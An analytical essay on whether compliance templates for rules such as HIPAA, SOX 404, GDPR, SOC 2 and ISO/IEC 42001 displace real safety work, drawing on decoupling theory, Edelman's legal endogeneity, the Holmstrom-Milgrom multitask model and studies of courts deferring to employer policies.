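# Compliance templates and whether they displace real safety work

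## What compliance templates are and who sells them

A compliance template is a ready-made policy, form, risk assessment or evidence list sold or shared for many organisations to reuse. Companies use templates to meet rules on accounting, health data, privacy and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Supporters see them as a cheap way for organisations without a specialist to adopt ordinary precautions. Critics suspect that many buyers file the documents and do nothing more, or that the documents replace safety work, meaning work that changes the likelihood or severity of harm.

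The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) offers one such template for free, a questionnaire that helps small medical practices assess the risks to their patients' data. Lisbon's master's thesis, *A Comparative Analysis of HIPAA Security Risk Assessments* (2018), applied it to two dental clinics. One question from the template appears below, lightly reworded, followed by the same item as it might read for the thesis's "Clinic B", based on Lisbon's findings.

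> **Generic:** Does the practice keep an exact copy of its electronic patient records on disk, on tape or in the cloud?
>
> **Clinic B:** About 10,000 patient records sit on one Windows 7 desktop computer under the front desk. One backup goes to an unencrypted drive on the desk, where a thief could take it along with the computer. The other backup, which nobody has tested, goes to a free cloud service that stores it unencrypted and does not meet the health-privacy rules. If the computer fails, the clinic loses about $8,000 a day.

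The owner of Clinic B could truthfully answer yes to the generic question. Only the second version contains anything that would worry a burglary victim or a regulator.

Yet Lisbon found these gaps while using the template. The version used then had 156 questions, of which roughly 100 mattered for clinics this small. Lisbon spent four to six hours with each owner, walking through the premises and asking follow-up questions, and had early advice from an experienced security auditor. The results show that a generic questionnaire can help a trained assessor find real weaknesses, but two clinics assessed this way provide little evidence of how a dentist would do alone with the form.

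The tool's official *Security Risk Assessment Tool v3.6.1 User Guide* (2026) similarly says the tool is "only as useful as the work that goes into" the assessment. Users must add any risk they know of that the questions miss, and finishing the questionnaire does not make them compliant. The overall "Risk Score" can mislead because it is the percentage of answers that fall short of what the tool expects, so a practice with one disastrous exposure and a hundred good answers gets a low score. Users rate the likelihood and impact of individual threats separately, using their own judgement.

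### What the rules ask for

Research on compliance paperwork often covers the same five sets of rules: three laws and two voluntary standards. They differ a good deal in who looks at the completed paperwork.

**SOX section 404.** The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 covers internal controls, which are procedures meant to prevent or detect errors or abuse, such as requiring two signatures for a payment. Section 404(a) requires the managers of every public company to assess their controls over financial reporting each year and publish the conclusion, according to *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a review by Congress's audit agency, the GAO. Managers may not call the controls effective if they find a material weakness, a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility of a significant error in the published accounts.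 Section 404(b) also requires an attestation, in which an outside auditor tests the controls and signs an opinion on them. Companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands are exempt from the attestation, as are some larger companies with low revenues and, for up to five years, many newly listed ones. A dedicated board, the PCAOB, inspects the auditors, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the board. The company ends up with a management statement in its annual report, the auditor's opinion if it needs one, and a large file of control descriptions and test results.

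The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) is the main US law on health data. Its Security Rule requires healthcare providers, insurers and the vendors who handle electronic patient data for them to carry out an "accurate and thorough" risk analysis. *Guidance on Risk Analysis*, from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), lists the steps: find where the data is, identify threats and weak points, check the protections already in place, estimate likelihood and impact, assign a risk level, and list what to fix. HHS prescribes no format and disclaims any "one-size-fits-all blueprint". Each practice has to make its own estimates. The American Medical Association gives the example of an unencrypted laptop that staff carry on home visits. Its loss is probable and the harm would be severe, so the risk is critical.

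The department's Office for Civil Rights enforces HIPAA's risk analysis requirement through investigations and does not approve analyses in advance. A practice keeps its own analysis, policies and vendor contracts until someone asks for them. In August 2025, as O'Connor, Erdmann and Dunlap recount, the office announced a settlement with BST & Co., a New York accounting firm, after investigating whether it had failed to do a proper analysis. *HHS OCR Risk Analysis Enforcement Initiative Continues Under New Administration*, a briefing from the law firm Wilson Elser, lists template forms and generic tools among the common deficiencies, since the analysis has to fit the organisation's own operations. This criticism conflicts slightly with the department's offer of a free questionnaire, unless one takes the warnings in the user guide seriously.

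**GDPR.** The General Data Protection Regulation has applied across the European Union since May 2018. An organisation needs a lawful basis for each use of personal data. It must tell people what it does with their data, let them see it and in many cases have it erased, and report serious breaches to the authorities within 72 hours. Where it relies on consent, people must be able to refuse freely and to withdraw as easily as they agreed. Most organisations must keep a register of their data processing and write an impact assessment before any processing likely to put people at high risk. National data protection authorities check compliance, often after a complaint, and can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The typical buyer of GDPR products has a privacy notice, a register, some impact assessments and a log of visitors' clicks on a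 cookie banner.

No law requires a SOC 2 report, but business customers ask for one before they trust a software supplier with their data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants wrote the criteria, which always cover security and can also cover availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The criteria are broad, and the supplier chooses its own controls to satisfy them, so it can use ready-made ones. An accounting firm, which the supplier hires and pays, then examines the controls. In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on their design at a single date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period of months. The supplier receives an attestation report, although people often call this "SOC 2 certification", and usually shows the report to customers in confidence.

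**ISO/IEC 42001** is a voluntary standard for how an organisation manages the AI systems it builds or uses. Two international standards bodies published it in December 2023. To meet it, an organisation must set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, choose controls, audit itself and have senior managers review the results. It must also write a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it has adopted or left out and gives reasons. An outside certification body can audit all this and issue a certificate, normally for three years with yearly follow-up visits. This is certification in the strict sense, in which an outside body states that an organisation meets a named standard. The certificate covers the management system and does not show that any particular AI model is safe.

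### The sellers and their prices

Law firms and trade associations supply model policies and contract clauses, sometimes for free to attract clients. Consultants fill in these documents, or interview staff and write new ones. Consent-software companies run cookie banners and store visitors' choices. Compliance automation platforms, such as Vanta, Drata and Delve, combine policy templates with software that connects to a customer's systems and collects evidence for an auditor, for example a record that every employee uses two-step login. Audit firms and certification bodies are paid to sign the final report or certificate.

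The best count of any part of this market is the list of privacy technology vendors compiled by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a membership body. *Privacy Tech Vendor Report, v1.4, expands as quickly as the marketplace* (Bracy, 2017) reported that the list grew from 51 vendors in January 2017 to 99 before the end of the year. By 2018 it had 192, an increase of about 276 percent from January 2017, though the law professor Ari Ezra Waldman, writing in ProMarket, put the increase at nearly 400 percent. The list passed 350 in 2021, according to AdExchanger's *The Privacy Tech Vendor Landscape Exploded In 2021* (2021), which linked the growth to GDPR. Growth then levelled off, with 364 vendors in IAPP's *Privacy Tech Vendor Report* (2022), the last edition before the association stopped updating it.

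These counts overstate the trade in templates. The products in IAPP's *How Privacy Tech Is Bought and Deployed* (2019) include privacy-programme assessments and cookie compliance, but also network monitoring and tools that remove names from data. Installing either of those last two changes how a company handles data, not just how it describes that handling. Vendors also often claim that their products cover more than they do. Waldman, who interviewed vendors and read their marketing, found that almost 72% at some point presented their products as achieving GDPR compliance in general, though most of the products were built to meet at most two or three of its many requirements.

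Investment in the sector has picked up after a few slow years. LaCasse's *Recent privacy tech vendor acquisitions may signal renewed investor interest* reported two large sales in 2025, including the data company Veeam's purchase of Securiti AI for $1.73 billion. AI governance is the newer line of business, and IAPP's *AI Governance Vendor Report 2026* sorts its suppliers into four groups: policy and compliance, technical assessment, assurance and auditing, and consulting. Templates belong mostly to the policy group. Measuring how a model behaves is much closer to safety work, but many firms sell both templates and measurement, and a customer may buy them as one package.

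Prices are clearest at the two ends of the market. The HHS questionnaire is free but takes time to complete. The SOX attestation is at the expensive end. Auditors rarely itemise its price, so GAO looked at what happened to audit fees when companies lost their exemption from it. In a sample of 96 companies, the median audit fee rose by $219,000, or 13%, in the year of the change, though the sample was too small and unrepresentative to generalise to the whole market.

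An SEC proposal from May 2026 allows a rough check on that figure. It would exempt companies with less than $2 billion of publicly held shares from the attestation, and newly listed companies of any size for five years. The SEC expects 26.7% of registered companies to become newly exempt, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*. *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, puts that at around 1,700 companies and the fees at stake at more than $400 million. That is about $235,000 per company, close to GAO's median. Umesh also reports that accounting firms are trying to protect those fees, which gives them a financial interest in defending the value of attestation.

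### Help, no effect and crowding out

Suppose, as an invented case, that the owner of a clinic like Clinic B has one free Saturday and a risk questionnaire to complete.

The questionnaire may help. An owner who had no plans to look at security reaches the question about backups, remembers the drive on the front desk and encrypts it. It may also do nothing, if that owner just ticks the boxes and files the printout. The clinic then loses a Saturday, and its patients are as safe as before. Or the owner may have meant to spend that Saturday testing whether the backups work, but fills in the form instead and then drops the test because the completed form feels like enough. This last outcome is crowding out, which means that compliance work causes less safety work to be done than would have been done without it.

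The printout could be identical whether the form did nothing or crowded out the test. An inspector could correctly judge it thin and generic in either case, but could not tell from the paper which had happened. The template's effect is *W* − *W*₀, where *W* is the safety work an organisation does with the template and *W*₀ is the work it would have done without it. The effect is positive if the template helps and negative if it crowds out other work. A bad document is at most a clue about *W*. It carries no information about *W*₀, which nobody observes directly. If the organisation would have done nothing without the template, *W*₀ is zero and there was nothing to crowd out. Crowding out can also occur when the document is careful and accurate, because writing it may have taken up the week in which the company's engineers would have fixed the fault it describes.

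Whether a template displaces safety work depends on what it is compared with. Someone choosing between a template and a tailored assessment needs to know what the organisation would do under the same rule if no template existed. It might hire a consultant, do its own analysis, or ignore the rule. A legislator needs to know what the organisation would do if there were no rule. A template could look harmful compared with a tailored assessment and still be better than no rule.

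Time saved on compliance does not automatically become safety work. GAO reports that companies exempt from the SOX attestation can redirect the time and money they save toward business growth and development. If all of the savings go to growth, the attestation was displacing growth rather than safety work. The effect may also differ between organisations. A week of form-filling could displace far more security work at a hospital with its own security team than at a dental practice with none, and the HHS tool is aimed at small and medium-sized providers.

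To estimate *W*₀, researchers need organisations that did not get the template or the rule but otherwise resemble those that did. Legal thresholds sometimes create such groups unintentionally. Before the SEC added a revenue test in 2020, established companies needed an auditor's opinion on their controls only if their publicly held shares were worth at least $75 million. Comparing companies just above and below that threshold tests the effect of requiring the auditor's opinion, not of a template, and it works only if companies did not limit their size to avoid the requirement.

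## Theory: how paperwork could displace safety work, or free time for it

A comparison group is useful only if researchers know what difference to look for. The difference might be fewer hours spent on safety, a policy that nobody follows, or a court that asks no further questions once it has seen the policy. Sociologists, legal scholars and economists have each described a way paperwork can fail or do harm, and scholars of regulation have described how it could help.

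### Policies that nobody follows, and policies that miss their goal

Decoupling is a lasting gap between an organisation's formal policies and what its staff do. Meyer and Rowan introduced the idea in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) to explain why so many organisations keep departments, plans and procedures that have little to do with their daily work. They argued that organisations adopt rules because outsiders expect them to, as well as to coordinate complicated work efficiently, which was the usual explanation. Investors, courts and government agencies trust an organisation that has the right offices and programmes and suspect one that lacks them, whether or not the programmes work.

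In one of their examples, a company needs safety rules, a safety department and No Smoking signs to avoid a charge of negligence, "regardless of their enforcement". In another, economic forecasts that perhaps nobody reads or believes still reassure investors and give managers something to cite after a plan fails. They describe the standard ways of organising a business as "prefabricated formulae" that any organisation can pick up, which also describes a compliance template fairly well.

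The gap opens because general rules often fit particular work badly. Enforcing every rule to the letter would disrupt a hospital's wards, but openly dropping the rules would lose it the trust of outsiders, so it keeps the rules on paper and lets the staff use their judgement. The hospital then has a reason to avoid close inspection, which would expose the gap. Accrediting bodies and government agencies often accept credentials at face value. Meyer and Rowan called the result a "logic of confidence", in which everyone assumes that everyone else is doing their job.

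This does not imply that decoupling makes anyone less safe. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupled organisations are less effective overall, and they thought that staff who feel trusted may work hard behind the scenes to keep things running. A nurse who ignores a badly written checklist to watch the patient has departed from policy, but the patient may benefit. In a separate argument about displacement, Meyer and Rowan expected that the more an organisation depends on outsiders' approval, the more time its managers will spend on its public image and the less on coordinating the work. They suggested experiments on how managers divide their time, but their paper contains propositions and examples, not measurements.

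An unused policy is also weak evidence of bad faith. In *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) used 359 interviews to study 17 multinational companies, and found that companies under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination from the centre, the gap between policy and practice was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned.

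Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, extended the idea of decoupling to policies that staff carry out but that do not serve their goal. In the familiar form, staff do not carry out the policy. Suppose the owner of Clinic B, the dental practice with its backup drive on the front desk, buys a policy that requires a daily backup and a signed log. If nobody makes the backups, that is the familiar form. If the receptionist makes one every evening, signs the log and leaves the drive next to the computer, that is the form they added, because the clinic is following its policy but a burglar could still take both copies of the data.

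Bromley and Powell connect the change to growing pressure on organisations to make their practices match their policies. Closer checking makes a policy harder to ignore, but does much less to fix a useless one. A SOC 2 Type 2 audit, for instance, could catch a missing backup. But the supplier chose the controls, and an auditor who compares the log with the policy will find nothing wrong at Clinic B, because the problem only shows up when somebody asks what would happen in a burglary.

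A useless policy that staff follow can also displace more safety work than one they ignore, because following it takes time every week, while an ignored policy takes almost no time after someone files it.

### How a policy becomes proof of compliance

Legal endogeneity is the sociologist Lauren Edelman's theory that courts and regulators come to define compliance by the structures organisations have already adopted. The law is "endogenous" in the sense that the organisations it governs help to produce its meaning. Edelman (2016), in *Working Law*, used the theory to explain a puzzle about American workplaces. Virtually all companies have policies against discrimination, yet women and minorities remain underrepresented, especially in senior jobs, and tend to earn less. The process has six stages:

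1. A legislature passes a broad law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by employers but leaves open much of what an employer must do to comply.
2. Lawyers, personnel managers and consultants tell employers what the law requires and how likely a lawsuit is. Most employers learn the law from these advisers and not from the statute.
3. Employers adopt what the advisers recommend, such as a written policy, a complaints procedure or diversity training, and copy one another until nearly everyone has the same things.
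4. Managers run these structures according to business priorities, a step Edelman calls "managerialization". A manager might treat a complaint of discrimination as a clash of personalities and try to smooth it over.
5. Employees and lawyers rely on the structures. An employee may use the complaints procedure instead of suing, and an employer that does get sued presents the procedure in its defence.
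6. Judges infer fair treatment from the existence of the policies, without examining whether they work.

After the sixth stage, every employer has a legal reason to adopt the same policies and a weaker reason to find out whether they reduce discrimination. The result is symbolic compliance, which means adopting the visible signs of obeying a rule without changing the practice the rule is aimed at. This can happen without anyone being dishonest. The judges' stage is the easiest to check because judges publish their reasoning, and researchers have tested it on court opinions.

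The law professor Kimberly Krawiec applied the theory to banks and financial regulation. Krawiec (2019), in *Let's Talk*, draws three conditions for symbolic compliance from Edelman's book: the law is ambiguous, there is no clear measure of outcomes, and intermediaries interpret the law for the organisations it covers. Ambiguity makes it hard to point to a definite breach, and it is hard to show that a policy has failed if nobody measures outcomes. Intermediaries tell organisations what counts as enough, and a consultant or template vendor has an obvious interest in including its own product. Krawiec stresses that financial institutions can also influence a law after it passes, through the way they interpret and carry it out, although lobbying beforehand gets more attention.

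These conditions fit some rules better than others. HIPAA's risk analysis meets all of them fairly well. The health department prescribes no format, a small clinic with terrible security can go for years without a breach, and many vendors offer to explain what the rule requires. Financial reporting has a better measure of outcomes, though a slow one, since a company that got its accounts wrong may have to correct them in public. Cookie banners have a quick measure, because software can record whether a website keeps tracking visitors who refused. Symbolic compliance could still be common with cookie banners, but it should be easy to detect.

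*Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), an essay from the same symposium as Krawiec's, accepts Edelman's account but argues that managerialization, or management's reworking of a law, does not always harm equality at work. It adds that market pressures and ordinary legal thinking often make it harmful. Similarly, a safety officer hired mainly to impress customers can still find a real fault.

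### When documents and safety work compete for the same hours

Decoupling and legal endogeneity explain how a document could change nothing, but economists have a more direct account of how it could displace something useful. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts with teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores. Supporters of such pay expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to drop whatever the tests leave out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom model an employer (the "principal") who wants several things from a worker (the "agent") and can measure some of them much better than others.

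In the simplest version of the model, the agent puts effort into each task until the reward for a little more effort equals the burden of it. The burden of one task can depend on how much of the other the agent is already doing. For example, an hour of safety work is harder to fit in after a day of form-filling than on an empty day.

The following illustration uses invented numbers in arbitrary units. Let *s* be the effort that goes into safety work and *D* the effort that the required documents take. Let *w* be the reward for each unit of safety effort, including customers' demands, fear of an accident and professional pride as well as money. Suppose the total cost of the effort is *s*²/2 + *D*²/2 + *ksD*, where *k* is the degree to which the two tasks compete. The rule fixes *D*, so the agent can only choose *s*. One more unit of safety effort brings in *w* and costs *s* + *kD*. Setting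 these equal gives

*s* = *w* − *kD*.

With *k* = 0.5, the results are as follows.

| Situation | *w* | *D* | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule about documents | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Staff write the documents from scratch | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Staff use a template | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Staff use a template and buyers accept it as proof of safety | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Because the template frees time, it more than doubles safety effort if the reward for safety stays the same. If customers start to accept the finished template as proof that the supplier is safe, they stop paying for anything beyond it, *w* falls to 0.2, and safety effort ends up lower than when the staff wrote everything themselves. The break-even point is *w* = 0.3, so in this example the template reduces safety effort only if it destroys more than half of the reward for real safety work. Legal endogeneity is one account of how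 that could happen, with judges and regulators in place of the customers.

The template looks slightly worse than no rule at all, even before buyers change their behaviour (0.5 against 0.6). But a real rule might also raise *w*, for instance through fines, which could make the template better than no rule.

The sign of *k* matters more than its size. If writing the documents makes safety work easier, perhaps because the author discovers hazards along the way, *k* is negative and the tasks help each other. With *k* = −0.5 and *w* back at 0.6, staff who write everything from scratch put 1.0 into safety, while staff who use the template put in only 0.7 because they skip the thinking that made safety work easier. So the same time-saving template can raise or lower safety effort, depending on how writing the documents affected staff's safety work.

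Holmstrom and Milgrom also worked out how strongly a principal should reward the task it can measure when it cannot measure the other one at all. With the costs used above, the best reward for documents is

(*B*₁ − *kB*₂) / (1 + *rσ*²(1 − *k*²)).

*B*₁ is the value to the principal of a little more work on documents, and *B*₂ the value of a little more safety work. The denominator shrinks the reward if the agent dislikes risk (*r*) or the measurement is noisy (*σ*²), but it cannot change the reward's sign. If *k* is 0.5 and safety work is worth 1, a regulator should reward documents only if they are worth more than 0.5. If they are worth 0.4, the regulator should discourage them despite their value, even if it can measure them perfectly.

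In the extreme case, the agent cares only about total effort, not how it is divided between the tasks. Any reward for the measured task then draws all the effort away from the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and infuriating. The bonus would draw effort away from care and attention to detail, which the contract cannot easily specify. A fixed payment works better, provided the builder is willing to do some good work without a bonus.

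One remedy in the model is to give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. A hospital with a compliance office and a separate security team has roughly done this, though the two still share a budget. The owner of a dental practice usually cannot do this. Holmstrom and Milgrom support their theory with evidence from sales forces and fast-food franchises, so the size and even the sign of *k* for compliance documents remain open questions.

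### The case for required planning

The opposing theory is that templates are useful because they lower the fixed cost of planning, spread known good practice, and leave a record that somebody can check. Its best statement comes from work on management-based regulation, in which the government requires companies to analyse their own risks and write their own plans for reducing them. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, compare this approach with the two traditional ones, prescribing a technology and setting a limit on the harm itself. They recommend it where companies differ too much for a single technology to suit them all and where the government cannot cheaply measure the harm.

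Inspectors cannot see or smell most of the dangerous bacteria in meat, and laboratory results may arrive after the meat has left the plant. In the late 1990s the US Department of Agriculture therefore began to require meat and poultry plants to identify the hazards at every stage of processing, set limits at the points where they could control them, monitor those points, correct any failures and keep records. The people who run a plant know far more than a visiting inspector about how it could go wrong. They may also be more willing to follow rules they wrote themselves.

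#### Lower costs

A company may skip looking for hazards because the search is expensive. Coglianese and Lazer give the example of a company with a 10% chance of finding an improvement worth $1 million, which gives the search an expected value of $100,000. Suppose, to extend their example, that a plan written from scratch costs $150,000. The company will then plan only if a regulator makes it. If a template lowers the cost to $50,000, the company has a reason to plan without being told to. The template's vendor works out the list of ordinary hazards once and can spread that cost over hundreds of customers. Small companies should gain the most, since a risk analysis for a company with ten employees costs more than a hundredth of one for a company with a thousand.

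This works only if people using the cheaper plan still find improvements. If the template's questions are so generic that the chance of finding the improvement falls to 3%, the search is worth $30,000, so even $50,000 is too much to pay for it.

#### Shared good practice

Regulators themselves publish something close to templates. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires seafood processors to write safety plans and also issues a detailed, non-binding guide. A processor that follows the guide will probably produce an acceptable plan, while one that uses other methods has to show scientifically that they are adequate. The guide lets a small processor use the regulator's expertise for free. Coglianese and Lazer warn that companies may come to treat such guidance as binding and lose the flexibility that justified the approach. Edelman's theory implies much the same risk.

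#### A record to check

Records let inspectors check some of what they did not see. The FDA could visit fish processors only about once a year, and in about half of those visits the production line it had picked was not running, so inspectors could check only the paperwork. But companies write the records, and Coglianese and Lazer point out that a company gains little by listing a hazard that inspectors are unlikely to spot, particularly if it is expensive to fix. They warn that companies may treat planning as "a paper exercise". Outside auditors can help an overstretched agency, but they have some incentive to be lenient with the clients who pay them.

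A duty to act on the plan can discourage planning. In the example above, suppose the search also has a 10% chance of finding a problem that the regulator will force the company to fix for $2 million. The expected gain of $100,000 becomes an expected loss of $100,000, and the company is better off not looking. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that the government can require planning without requiring follow-through only if the company will want to act on what it finds. They think regulators more often have to enforce both.

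Massachusetts's Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989 requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less, but does not require them to carry out the plans. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects in their plans. *Chemical Reaction*, an article in CommonWealth Beacon, describes one such company, Acushnet, which replaced a toxic solvent that cost it $20,000 a year with a cheaper water-based cleaner. Its environmental director said the law "took us to the next level", although the company was already committed to environmental planning when the law passed. Neither the survey nor the Acushnet example can show how much would have happened without the law.

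### What happened when governments required plans

In 2000 and 2001 the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth, less than 1% of those it inspected. It found significant violations of the food safety programme's planning rules at 44 of them, in 42 cases because the hazard analysis was incomplete. Coglianese and Lazer also report that *Salmonella* became 10 to 60% less common than before the rules, depending on the type of meat. Safety can evidently improve even when paperwork is poor, but the *Salmonella* figures do not prove that planning caused the fall. They have no comparison group, and the department introduced bacterial testing with limits for *Salmonella* in the same reform.

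A better test comes from pollution control. Fourteen US states adopted planning rules for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare those subject to the rules with the rest. Toxic releases, measured in pounds, fell more at plants subject to the rules. These plants were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for example by changing a process so that it creates less waste. Unlike the Massachusetts survey, this design accounts for improvements that were happening across the country anyway.

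Bennear's result is evidence against the view that required planning is always an empty ritual, or that it always displaces more useful work. Its two main weaknesses are that the states that adopted the rules may have differed from the others in ways that also affected pollution, and that the plants report their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a working paper on pollution-prevention programmes, notes that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. Bennear's study also tests a duty to plan, not the use of templates, so it doesn't show whether a plant that bought a standard plan did as well as one that wrote its own.

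In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash drew on four empirical studies and found that such strategies can improve environmental results. But they thought the gains were unlikely to be large or reliable enough for society to make these strategies its main form of protection.

### Predictions that would tell the theories apart

The optimists and the pessimists largely describe the same settings, those where outcomes are hard to measure. Coglianese and Lazer recommend required planning in such settings when no single technical rule would work, and Krawiec expects symbolic compliance in them when the law is also vague. Templates may therefore be most useful where it is hardest to tell whether they work, and knowing what kind of rule a company faces will not show whether its templates help or displace safety work. But the theories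 predict different changes in what people do and in how much harm follows.

| What researchers could measure | If paperwork displaces safety work | If paperwork changes nothing | If paperwork helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on safety after a new planning rule | Fall, most where the same staff do both | Stay the same | Rise, most where there was no plan before |
| Hours spent on safety after a template replaces documents written from scratch | Rise, unless buyers stop looking any further | Stay the same | Fall, if writing the documents was what exposed the hazards |
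| Accidents, data breaches or accounting errors after a new planning rule | Rise | Stay the same | Fall |

In the second row, a rise in safety hours after a company switches to a template counts in favour of the template, but it also suggests that the old paperwork had been displacing safety work.

Averages could hide opposite effects. Coglianese and Nash describe a study of pulp and paper mills in four countries that sorted managers into types, from "true believers", who go well beyond the law, to "environmental laggards", who resist even their basic duties. A template might help the laggards but hinder the true believers. Companies with poor safety may also be the keenest to buy a template or certificate, in which case a simple comparison of buyers with non-buyers would make the product look worse than it is.

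Stricter audits would help distinguish the two forms of decoupling. Suppose auditors start to check what staff do, and staff begin to follow the policy. If accidents then fall, the policy was sound and staff had been ignoring it. If accidents stay where they were, the policy was not much use.

Legal endogeneity also predicts that buyers and judges will ask what safety work is behind a template when it is new, but will ask less as it spreads. The reward for real safety work would then shrink. The same template could therefore help its early users and do harm ten years later, and a study that covers only the first year or two after a rule takes effect could miss that harm.

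## Court opinions and prosecutors' rules: when paper counts as compliance

In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested whether judges ask less about a policy as it spreads. They used a random sample of 1,024 opinions that US federal courts issued in employment discrimination cases between 1965 and 1999.

The researchers drew their sample from Westlaw, a legal database. They put trial and appeals court opinions in date order, leaving out the Supreme Court, and took every fiftieth. If a case did not decide a discrimination claim on its merits, they moved on to the next. Law students with at least 100 hours of training then recorded how each opinion treated 45 kinds of workplace structure, such as antidiscrimination policies, grievance procedures, employee handbooks and formal disciplinary systems.

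For each structure, the students noted whether the judge mentioned it, whether the judge thought it relevant to the discrimination claim, and whether the judge deferred to it. A judge deferred by treating the structure as a sign that the employer had not discriminated, either without examining whether the structure was adequate or despite strong evidence that it wasn't.

In the clearest cases, the judge never asked whether the employer's compliance structure worked. In 1984 an appeals court overturned a finding of race discrimination against W. A. Foote Memorial Hospital, pointing out that the dismissed employee had not used the hospital's grievance procedure, even though the personnel director had told him it would be "useless" to do so. The court also accepted that the hospital had been reducing its staff, although he was the only person to lose his job. Other judges called a structure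 adequate while citing facts that showed it was not. A few admitted the flaw but still counted the structure in the employer's favor. In a case from 2000, just after the sample ends, an employer's harassment policy required a woman to complain first to her immediate supervisor, who was the man she accused. The court ruled for the employer because "any reasonable policy will do".

A woman won a 1986 case against Mississippi Power & Light after the court examined the company's rule against nepotism instead of deferring to it. The company had cited the rule when it refused to promote her, because her husband also worked there. The court found that the rule did not cover her promotion and that the company had often ignored it for men whose wives worked there. Opinions that looked much more briefly at whether a structure worked were also left out of the deference category, so the counts of deference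 are probably too low.

Trial judges deferred to at least one structure in 20 to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s, and in more than 35% by 1999. Appeals courts never deferred before 1980, but did so in almost 30% of opinions by the mid-1990s. Part of the rise may be because the number of employers with a policy to show the court grew throughout the period. New Supreme Court doctrine explains little of it. The two rulings that made grievance procedures a recognised defence in harassment cases came only in 1998, and judges deferred more often in cases about an employer's intent, where those rulings did not apply.

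Edelman and colleagues found that judges were most likely to defer when they had to rule on something nobody could see directly, such as intent. Deference was also more likely when the employee had little clout. The first finding fits the theory's prediction that symbolic compliance will thrive where outcomes are hard to measure.

### What deference was worth to employers

Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, found that employees won at least a partial victory in 43% of the same opinions. Each structure that a judge deferred to cut the odds of such a victory by about two-thirds, after allowing for the type of court, the kind of claim, the year, the judge's politics and other factors. For an employee with an average chance of winning, deference to one structure the judge had not examined would lower that chance from 43% to about 20%, almost the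 same as the 19% or so expected if the judge had examined the structure and found it adequate.

Judges examined about as many structures as they deferred to, and they found nearly half of the examined ones inadequate. The share may be lower among the rest, because judges may have been more likely to examine policies that seemed weak. Even so, the finding suggests that a closer look would have changed some of the other cases.

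Some of the link between deference and defeat is a matter of definition, because a judge who cites a policy as evidence of fair treatment is already leaning towards the employer. The judge may even have decided on other grounds and added the policy as support. Krieger and colleagues accept that readers can't tell from an opinion which came first, but they give some reasons to doubt that judges were mostly looking for an excuse. The link held when they compared opinions by the same judge, and it was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise sided with employees more often. It also held in 450 opinions on intentional discrimination where the employer had asked to win without a trial. Judges may not draw inferences against the employee at that stage, so a judge who did so was probably unaware of it, although a judge who has made up his mind can also break that rule knowingly. Whatever the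 judge's reasons, other employers can learn from the published ruling that having a policy may be enough.

The opinions are good evidence of how judges reason, but they do not measure discrimination and are poor evidence of whether the policies work. Most complaints never reach a judge, and those that do are not typical. A lawyer may advise an employee who skipped the grievance procedure not to sue, and that case never enters the sample. Krieger and colleagues therefore think their figures understate how much such policies weaken employees' rights. But a grievance procedure that settled a complaint fairly would also prevent a lawsuit.

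### Whether the policies change who gets promoted

In *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's book, Catherine Albiston, who helped write the 2011 study, asks under what conditions symbolic structures might be effective. She also asks why some symbols of compliance catch on and others do not, and whether legal reform could limit the process. She does not reject the theory's main claim, but treats these questions as gaps for future research to fill.

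The sociologist Frank Dobbin also mostly admires the book. In his review, *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, he calls its evidence "overwhelming". He allows that symbolic measures sometimes promote opportunity, but thinks they survive because they work in court. He sees the same pattern in accounting. After the scandals that led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, he writes, companies paid consultants to draft their ethics codes and got "one-size-fits-all guidelines with no teeth". That is a direct complaint about templates, but the review gives no data to support it.

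*Are Diversity Programs Merely Ceremonial?* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2017) argues that executives don't know which measures will change nothing, so they can't be choosing them deliberately, as writers on symbolic compliance often suppose. An executive who wanted an empty gesture could pick an effective measure by accident. Even committed reformers choose badly. Women in management tend to champion diversity training, which does little, and neglect mentoring, which usually helps. Government lawyers who negotiate settlements in discrimination suits also ask for measures that don't work.

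Edelman's theory can still hold despite this, since it does not require bad faith. But the word "symbolic" becomes a poor guide to what a measure does. Dobbin and Kalev point out that diversity managers and task forces, which earlier researchers had described as largely symbolic, are among the most effective measures.

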